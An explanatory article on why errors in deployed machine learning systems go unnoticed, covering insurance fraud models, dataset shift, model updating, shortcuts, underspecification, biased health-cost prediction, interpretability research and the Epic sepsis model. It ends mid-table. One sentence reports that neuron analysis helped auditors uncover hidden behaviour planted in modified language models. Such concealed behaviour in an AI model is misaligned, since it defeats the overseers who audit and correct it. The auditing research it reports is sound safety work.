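# Hidden errors in deployed machine learning systems: why they are found late, and what updates and self-learning change

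## What counts as a hidden error, and how do deployed models change?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. To build a model that flags suspicious insurance claims, for example, a training procedure goes through past claims with known outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those outcomes reasonably well. Banks use such models to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to warn of deteriorating patients. Chatbots work on the same principle, but they are trained on text and at a far larger scale. A model is deployed once people use its outputs in real decisions.

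### From past claims to a working model

Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, built a model of this kind with data from Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers. It ranks incoming claims by how likely they are to involve money laundering, which at an insurer usually overlaps with fraud (for example, someone insures a stolen car and then reports it damaged). The data included about 2.5 million ordinary claims from 2020 to 2025, 1,582 claims that Fremtind's investigators had concluded were fraud, 1,800 that looked suspicious but lacked the evidence for a police report, and 148 for which the insurer had refused payment and reported the customer to the authorities for suspected laundering. The model receives 66 inputs, or features, for each claim, including the customer's other policies, earlier claims, premium payments and income. All of them are available when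 the customer registers the claim. A model trained on facts that only emerge later would perform very well in testing but be useless for new claims, because those facts would not yet be known.

The outcome attached to each past claim is its label. To check whether a model generalizes, developers hold back part of the labelled data as a test set and compare the model's outputs with those labels, which were not used in training. Goldar and colleagues trained on earlier claims and tested on later ones, to imitate real use, and kept one claim per customer so that no one appeared in both sets. The choice of label made a large difference. A model trained on the 148 laundering cases alone placed 53 percent of the laundering cases in the test data near the top of its ranking (a weighted average over the top 2, 4 and 6 percent of claims). When the team treated every investigated claim as one "suspicious"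 class, the figure rose to 65 percent.

The labels may also be wrong. Fremtind settles 99.9 percent of claims without any investigation and treats them as legitimate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes the same pattern across the industry. An insurer can establish fraud only by investigating, and it typically investigates the claims that its model already scores highest, so a "legitimate" label mostly means that nobody investigated the claim. If a fraudulent claim slipped through in 2021, it is recorded as legitimate, and a model that passes a similar claim today is scored as correct. The positive labels are uncertain too. Judging by public court records, none of Fremtind's reported cases has led to a prosecution for money laundering.

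### Measuring how good a model is

Take an invented test: 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a model that sends the 300 highest-scoring claims to investigators.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 60 of 300, or 20 percent. Accuracy is nearly useless when fraud is this rare, because the model classifies 97.2 percent of claims correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would be correct for 99 percent.

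Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the score above which the insurer flags a claim. A third measure, the AUROC, does not depend on this cutoff. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The test contains 990,000 such pairs (100 fraudulent claims times 9,900 honest ones), so an AUROC of 0.9 means that the fraudulent claim scores higher in 891,000 of them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means that every fraudulent claim scores higher than every honest one.

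A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026), five models trained on raw car-insurance data correctly passed more than 90 percent of honest claims but caught fewer than 20 percent of fraudulent ones, because honest claims dominated the training data. The Fremtind model finds most laundering cases near the top of its ranking, but its average precision, which summarises positive predictive value over all cut-offs, is about 2 percent. That may be acceptable when the alternative is searching at random, but an insurer that saw only the 65 percent figure would badly misjudge the investigators' workload.

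### Hidden errors and their origins

A hidden error is a fault already present in a deployed system that its users and operators have not noticed. The 40 missed frauds and 240 false alarms in the table don't count, because the insurer has measured them and can plan around them. But there would be a hidden error if, unknown to the insurer, all 40 missed claims came through one network of repair shops, or if sensitivity had fallen to 30 percent since the test and the insurer still believed it was 60 percent. Such faults produce silent failures, which are wrong outputs that raise no software error and look like any other output. For example, a fraudulent claim may get a score of 0.02, just as an honest one might.

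Some faults are already present when a model is released. Goldar and colleagues guarded against one. The number of claims investigated at Fremtind varied over the years, perhaps with staffing or regulatory pressure, so a model could have learned to treat signs of when a claim arrived as signs that it was suspicious. To reduce that risk, the team removed some of the legitimate claims from periods with few investigations. Otherwise, the model might have scored well on old data by relying on a pattern that would not help it assess new claims.

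Other faults appear because conditions change after a model is deployed and the model does not. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) recount in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk from heart surgery, went out of date quickly because surgical outcomes improved so fast. The change can also be sudden. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that a widely used sepsis warning system had to be taken out of service during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed patient population.

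People also introduce faults later, when they change a system that used to work. Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, changed the code of its Online Model Server on March 17, 2022, and fixed the resulting error by April 8. Equifax estimated that the change lowered the credit scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Nationwide, it led to inaccurate scores for hundreds of thousands of people, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025). The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that Equifax had let "test code" into the live server for a scoring model. Equifax did not tell the lenders and insurers that had relied on the scores until that summer, Legal Newsline reported.

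The origin of a fault determines which check could have caught it. Better testing before release might have exposed a model that relied on the calendar, but it could not have revealed the pandemic or the Equifax code, since neither existed yet. Some origins are hard to classify. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a hospital that replaces its patient-record software. The diagnostic model then receives the same information in a different format, and its performance drops. For the model's developer this is a change in the outside world, although the hospital would call it an IT upgrade.

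### Dataset shift

Statisticians have more exact terms for how the world can change. Here x stands for the features of a claim and y for its label. P(x) describes how common each sort of claim is, P(y) describes how common fraud is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a claim with features x is fraudulent, which is what a fraud model estimates. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) in use differs from the one in the training data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies the main types by which parts of that distribution change and which stay the same.

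Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose an insurer starts selling through a price-comparison site and receives many more claims from young drivers. A claim with the same features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before, so a perfect model would still estimate the probability of fraud correctly. A real model may have been trained on few claims from young drivers, and its estimates for them may have been poor before the shift exposed the problem.

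Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y), what fraudulent and honest claims look like, stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the share of fraudulent claims from 1 to 2 percent, and the new fraudsters behave just like the old ones. The invented test above would then include 200 fraudulent claims. The model would catch 120 of them and raise about 238 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would rise from 20 percent to about a third. Sensitivity and AUROC would not change, but a claim's score, read as a probability, would be too low. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y) times P(y), divided by P(x), so a change in how common fraud is also changes the probability that any given claim is fraudulent. González and colleagues point out that P(y|x) can therefore change even when the meaning of "fraud" does not, contrary to a natural first impression.

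Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. For example, if detailed photographs of the damage used to be a sign of an honest claim, they may no longer be one once fraudsters learn to fake them. Redefining the label can have the same effect. Fremtind's staff applied the internal code for "suspicious but unproven" more often over the years. If that reflects a change in labeling habits rather than in fraud, identical claims from 2020 and 2025 could carry different labels.

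The terminology is inconsistent. González and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" among the names for label shift, and many writers use "drift" and "shift" interchangeably. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that types of shift occur together more often than not, and warns that two datasets can look alike even when there is a shift between them. In concept shift, for example, P(x) may not change at all, so someone who watches only the incoming claims will see nothing unusual.

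### How models get updated

González and colleagues argue that no model can be robust to arbitrary concept shift. Someone has to supply new labelled examples and retrain the model. How often models are retrained, and who monitors them in between, varies widely.

A locked model keeps its parameters until its maker releases a new version. In what Hatherley calls conventional updating, releases are infrequent and monitoring is minimal. Developers gather data and retrain the model after a user complains or an occasional technical audit finds a problem. EuroSCORE's successor came about 13 years after the original. Developers can also retrain on a fixed schedule, as they do every year with QRISK, a score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. This shortens the delay, but even a new version can be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues note that if an outcome becomes steadily more common while the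 data are being collected, the fitted model will match the middle of that period. If fraud rose steadily, a model fitted to claims from 2020 to 2025 would match the fraud rate at about the end of 2022.

Dynamic updating, in Hatherley's scheme, adds constant monitoring. The operator tracks performance as the system runs and retrains when the figures call for it, but each update is still a separate release that someone can test first. Continuous updating removes that pause. New data flow back into the model as a matter of routine, and its parameters keep changing, in some designs with every new case and with older data gradually discounted. This is self-learning in the full sense. (Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic" for this last arrangement, so the word needs care when reading the two side by side.)

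Continuous updating responds to change fastest but is the hardest to check. A patient whose condition has not changed can get a different risk estimate in June than in May. If the model changes with every case, each version can be tested only on the next case, and Jenkins and colleagues conclude that one has to validate the system that produces the versions rather than any single version. In 2021 they found that such models were rarely used in healthcare, partly because they lacked a steady supply of reliable outcomes. An insurer's fraud model has a similar problem because it influences which claims ever get a label, which starts a feedback loop.

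Retraining can also introduce the kind of errors it is meant to fix. Hatherley notes that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals start with identical copies of a model and retrain them on their own patients' data, the two versions may give different answers for the same case. Users usually cannot tell why a new version answers differently from the old one, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* likewise warns that frequent updates may introduce new biases unless someone evaluates the updates carefully, and that there is little guidance on how to do so.

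### Changes that leave the parameters alone

A deployed system can change even when its model is locked. An insurer that starts sending the top 2 percent of claims to investigators instead of the top 4 percent changes thousands of decisions without changing the model's parameters. Changes to the data pipeline that feeds a model or the software that runs it can also alter the system's output. So can changes to a chatbot's settings or system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages.

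Three such changes at Anthropic overlapped in the spring of 2026, and users complained that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to these changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, which lowered performance by about 3 percent in a later test. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's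 API were not affected.

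## Why do tests before release miss errors, and what does opacity add?

Before releasing a model, developers usually run it on a test set and count the errors. The error rate is an average, so a small group of badly handled cases barely affects it. Suppose a model gets about 5 percent of 10,000 test claims wrong, but 40 percent of the 50 claims that concern farm machinery. It makes 20 errors on those 50 claims instead of the two or three expected at the usual rate, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. Chance alone would typically shift the rate by about that much in a fresh sample of 10,000 claims, so nobody could infer the fault from the overall rate.

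An analyst who looked at the farm claims separately would see the problem, but would first have to think of checking that group. The Fremtind model has 66 features, which form 2,145 pairs. If the analyst split each feature into high and low values, each pair would give four groups, for a total of 8,580. If the analyst tested every group at the usual 5 percent significance level, more than 400 would look abnormal by chance, even if the model worked equally well everywhere.

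Rare failures are even harder to catch in tests. If a system fails with probability p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. For a failure rate of 0.3 percent and 1,000 tests, that chance is about 5 percent. A perfect record in 1,000 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by n. A system with that record could still fail 3,000 times in a million decisions. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developers would need three million tests without a failure.

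Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

More test cases of the same kind would narrow the margin of error, but they would not expose a shortcut, leaked data, an arbitrary choice between equally good models, or a wrong target.

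### Shortcuts and leaked data

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a hospital's emergency department has its own scanner, for example, the scanner type will predict fractures quite well at that hospital, including in a test set of images taken there.

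Sometimes a model's fault raises its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information, and a model that used it would score higher than one that ignored it. In use, the model is supposed to help a doctor who has not yet decided whether a lesion is suspicious, so there may be no ink. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) and similar work call such models "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. According to the 2026 study, their performance can drop sharply when the misleading feature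 changes or disappears, especially for minority groups.

A related problem is data leakage, where the training or test data contain information that the model will not have in use. For example, a claims table might include the date an investigator interviewed the customer, which is filled in only if someone already suspects fraud. Goldar and colleagues avoided this by using only facts available when the customer registers the claim. Critics raised a similar worry about the Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system that used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input.

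Information can also leak from the training set into the test set. Suppose that 60 of 100 fraudulent test claims come from customers whose other claims were in the training data, and that the model detects all 60. If it detects only 20 percent of the other 40, it finds 68 frauds in total, and the insurer will report a sensitivity of 68 percent, although the figure for new customers is 20 percent. The Fremtind team avoided this problem by keeping only one claim per customer. Such a leak can be hard to notice afterwards because the code runs normally and the result looks good.

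### Equal scores, different behavior

A test may fail to determine which model the developers get, even if the data are clean and no misleading features improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. Which of these models the developers get depends on small technical choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

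A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 per day when β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10, so early data fit both pairs of values equally well. But with the first pair, about 23 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 40 percent. In simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

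The team then looked for the same effect in large neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple computing units. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. When the team pixelated the test images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

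The medical results are less dramatic but closer to real use. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease had similar AUROCs on 3,712 ordinary test images. On 287 images from a camera type that was not in the training data, their AUROCs varied more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007). Accuracy on some skin types also seemed to vary between ten versions of a skin-disease model, but the variation was hard to attribute to small samples for only one type (p = 0.03), in an analysis the researchers call exploratory. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure from British data. Performance on a British test set was only weakly correlated (0.135) with performance on people of other backgrounds, so choosing the score that did best on the British test set was a poor way to find one that would work well for other groups.

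A skin-cancer model has to give up some test accuracy to ignore the ink, whereas an underspecified procedure could have returned a better-behaved model that was just as accurate, but the developers had no measurement for identifying it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. Developers can compare performance across patient groups, test on a new camera, or change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For each test, someone has to specify in advance what should stay the same.

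### The health-cost algorithm

A model can also predict its label accurately when the label is the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

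Working with a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients for 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrollment. Doctors of patients above the 55th percentile received background information and were asked to consider the program. The researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with the patient's actual health as well as with the cost of treatment.

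At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. To estimate the effect on enrollment, the team simulated a fairer selection, replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both groups at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

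The algorithm used a year of insurance data, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients had costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An evaluator who checked the predictions against costs would have concluded that the algorithm was not biased against Black patients.

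Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. Because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally sick, an accurate prediction of cost necessarily underestimated their need.

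Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and reported results for the remaining third.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in top 3 percent of scores | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
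| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The industry also usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries had used this measure to compare the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, so its comparison could not detect errors caused by using cost as the label.

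Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the error. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, and changed nothing else in the procedure. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The repair required a second measure of the outcome, taken from records that the original evaluation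 did not use, and a larger test set would not have prompted it.

### Where opacity comes from

The manufacturer's customers could not easily have done this study themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are typically proprietary, and that outsiders rarely see the training data or what the model is supposed to predict. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), lists such secrecy as one of three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may withhold a system's workings to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming it. The second source is a lack of skill, because someone who cannot read code or statistics learns little from a published model. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models, which may prevent even an expert with full access from following how thousands or billions of parameters combine to produce an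 answer.

These sources of opacity call for different remedies. A contract or a court order can end secrecy, and an insurer can hire a statistician, but neither step makes a large neural network understandable. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's page for research on the inner workings of models, calls it surprising that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

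Opacity prevents people from finding shortcuts and wrong labels by reading the model, though it does not cause them. In the 1990s, for example, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. However, a separate model trained on the same data used rules that people could read, and one rule predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

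The pattern was real, because hospitals considered asthma patients with pneumonia to be in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. Using a model to send them home as low-risk would have taken away the care that made their risk low. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, and decided against using it on patients. A test set could not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them counted as correct.

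In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalized additive model, which computes a separate contribution for each feature and for selected pairs of features, then adds them up. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma effect appeared in one of the graphs, and the team could correct or remove it without retraining the rest of the model. The model was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives they tried. Doctors or others with medical knowledge were still needed to recognize that the asthma graph was dangerous.

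### Do explanations expose faults that nobody suspects?

Many organizations use opaque models and add an explanation method afterwards. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether three families of such methods can reveal a shortcut the user does not already know about. Feature attribution marks the parts of an image that influenced the output, usually as a heat map. Concept activation measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most affected a prediction.

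The team planted shortcuts in the training data so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates bone age. In the hand data, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty. Other versions contained a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the shortcut to an image changed its answer to the class associated with that shortcut more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut.

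The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and gave a defective model images that contained it. The methods were much worse at revealing the background blur, which the researchers class as a non-visible signal. The explanations gave no reliable warning on images without the shortcut, which may be the only images a user has if nobody suspects it. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in sound models that did not use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault.

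The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the design warned participants about possible shortcuts and half did not. These are the median ratings for the defective models:

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
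|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the defective model with any of the explanation methods. Among those who had been warned, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models, using methods that existed by 2022, so the result may not hold for claims data or chatbots.

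*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favorable, claiming in its title that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts. It too relies on comparing the explanations of models that use a shortcut with those of models that don't. This is a sensible way to measure whether an explanation contains useful information, but an insurer with a single fraud model has no version without the shortcut to compare it with. A person may also miss a difference that a statistical comparison can detect.

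Later work has made the search for shortcuts less dependent on what researchers already suspect. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that studies of text models mostly look for shortcuts that researchers already knew about or had planted, often extreme ones. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) instead searches without a list, by looking for features shared by examples that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. If a model labels both ducks and sparrows as waterbirds when there is water behind them, the background is a likely cause. However, the method needs labelled counterexamples, so it would not find this shortcut in a collection with no sparrows near water.

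There may also be no single place in a network to inspect. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread across the layers. Early layers mostly pick up the misleading feature, while later ones mostly lose the information the model should have used. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that attribution can miss shortcuts that vary in position between images or appear in only some of them.

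### Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Another line of research tries to understand the network itself. The network's basic computing units, called neurons, become active in response to certain patterns. Many researchers had concluded that single neurons were poor objects of study because they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual solution was to train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activity down into features that were each closer to a single concept.

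That solution has had mixed results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders show promise when shortcuts are simple but often fail on data that differ from the training data, which is where shortcuts cause errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders can produce "convincing-looking features" and that no theorem guarantees a complete account of the model.

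In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. In the old image model that had helped to establish the standard view, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

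Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible result in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, and in both cases it promoted the word "John" (John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The second part, *Using Neurons For Safety Applications* (2026), found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behavior in modified models.

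The main dispute is how much of a model a person would have to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning only a few matter for any given word. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised prediction loss by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per word or word fragment grew about twentyfold.

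If Cammarata is right, scale causes less opacity than most researchers believed, and an investigator may be able to study a network directly. That would make it easier to confirm a suspected shortcut, but it would not show which of many readable neurons represents something the model ought to ignore. An explanation checked only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding, so *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests using the explanation to predict when the model will fail and then seeing whether it does.

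### Is explanation necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organizations should use models people can understand from the start. An explanation added afterwards is usually a simplified imitation of the original model. If the imitation always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that understandable models are generally less accurate. For tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous claims, the difference in accuracy is often negligible. Underspecification supports this argument, because if many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

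The case for readable models is much weaker for photographs and free text, where nobody has one that can match a large neural network. People may also miss a fault even when the model is readable. The health-care algorithm's central flaw was that it predicted cost. Anyone told this could have recognized the flaw, but the whole industry considered cost a reasonable target.

Computational reliabilism holds that users can do without such understanding. In Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's version (2018), a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, and later work extends this to machine learning. On this view, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should defer to it if it is demonstrably better at such diagnoses. A good test score is only part of the evidence that proponents ask for. Hatherley explains that they look for evidence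 of reliability in the system's technical quality, its use of established scientific knowledge, and how well it fits the aims of the communities that are to accept it.

Hatherley objects that reliability depends on the level at which it is measured. A system may be better than doctors for the population as a whole but worse for a local community or for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. In the farm-machinery example, the model is right on about 95 percent of all claims but 60 percent of farm claims. A claims handler who knows only the overall figure would trust its verdict on a damaged tractor far too much. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is a practical problem for a model with thousands of possible subgroups.

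The number of tests also limits what testing can show. By the rule of three, 1,000 representative tests without a failure are decent evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If that rate is acceptable, demanding an explanation as well may add little. But no ordinary test program can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a million. Updates make this worse, because the evidence applies only to the version that the developers tested.

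Reliabilists can reply that their other kinds of evidence fill the gap, which is partly true. The asthma rule conflicts with medical knowledge, so the pneumonia model should fail on that evidence, but someone has to discover the rule first. A tester could do this without opening the model, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that the predicted risk is lower with asthma. If the model used a few dozen medical features, a hospital could check every one this way and show the results to its doctors. An X-ray has thousands of pixels instead of a list of medical features, so the tester would have to guess that a hospital tag in the corner was worth removing.

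## How long do errors stay hidden, and what brings them to light?

An error that gets past testing may last a few weeks or many years. The delay has five stages: the error begins, it leaves a trace, someone notices the trace, someone connects it with the model, and the maker or operator corrects the model.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on file with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives unusually exact dates for a software fault at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The fault began with the release of August 20, 2025. The first recorded sign of it came 33 days later, on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its monitoring of cars on the road. The release of November 5, 77 days after the fault began, contained the intended repair and was the first outside the recall.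 It helped Waymo that the error happened on a public street, in a car driven only by software.

### What lengthens each stage

A fault has no visible effect until a case triggers it, and often nobody can detect the error until the true label is known. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within five years, nobody can fully check this year's predictions for another five years.

Some errors stay hidden because the labels that would reveal them never arrive. A bank that rejects 1,000 loan applicants does not learn which of them would have repaid. If it wrongly rejected 200, its books show no loss. Wrong approvals show up as defaults, so a bank that judges its model by the loans it made sees only one of the two kinds of error.

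Harm spread thinly over many people is hard to notice even when the labels are good. If a model's error rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, an analyst who knows the old rate would have to check about 3,900 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. A single customer could not detect it, and an office that checks 50 cases a month would need six and a half years. Forty such offices that pooled their results would need two months.

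People who notice bad outcomes may blame something else, such as staffing or an unusual run of patients. To connect the outcomes with the model, someone needs both the model's outputs and the true results, and outsiders rarely have either. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the health-cost algorithm because a hospital gave them both the scores and the medical records.

Correcting an error also takes time, and fixing the model does not undo decisions made with the faulty version. By the time Equifax corrected its scoring code, for example, lenders had already used the wrong scores.

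### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths, and early treatment is vital. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves more than half of US patients, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which alerts staff when a patient's score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

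The alerts were an early sign of a problem. They caused "a lot of moral distress" among nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient, according to a comment in MedCity News (2021). But frequent alerts don't prove that a model is bad, because the patients may really be that sick. To find out, someone had to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients.

Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that oversees such tools at the University of Michigan's hospitals, did this with colleagues for 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Their published counts give the following table, for an alert threshold of 6:

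| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

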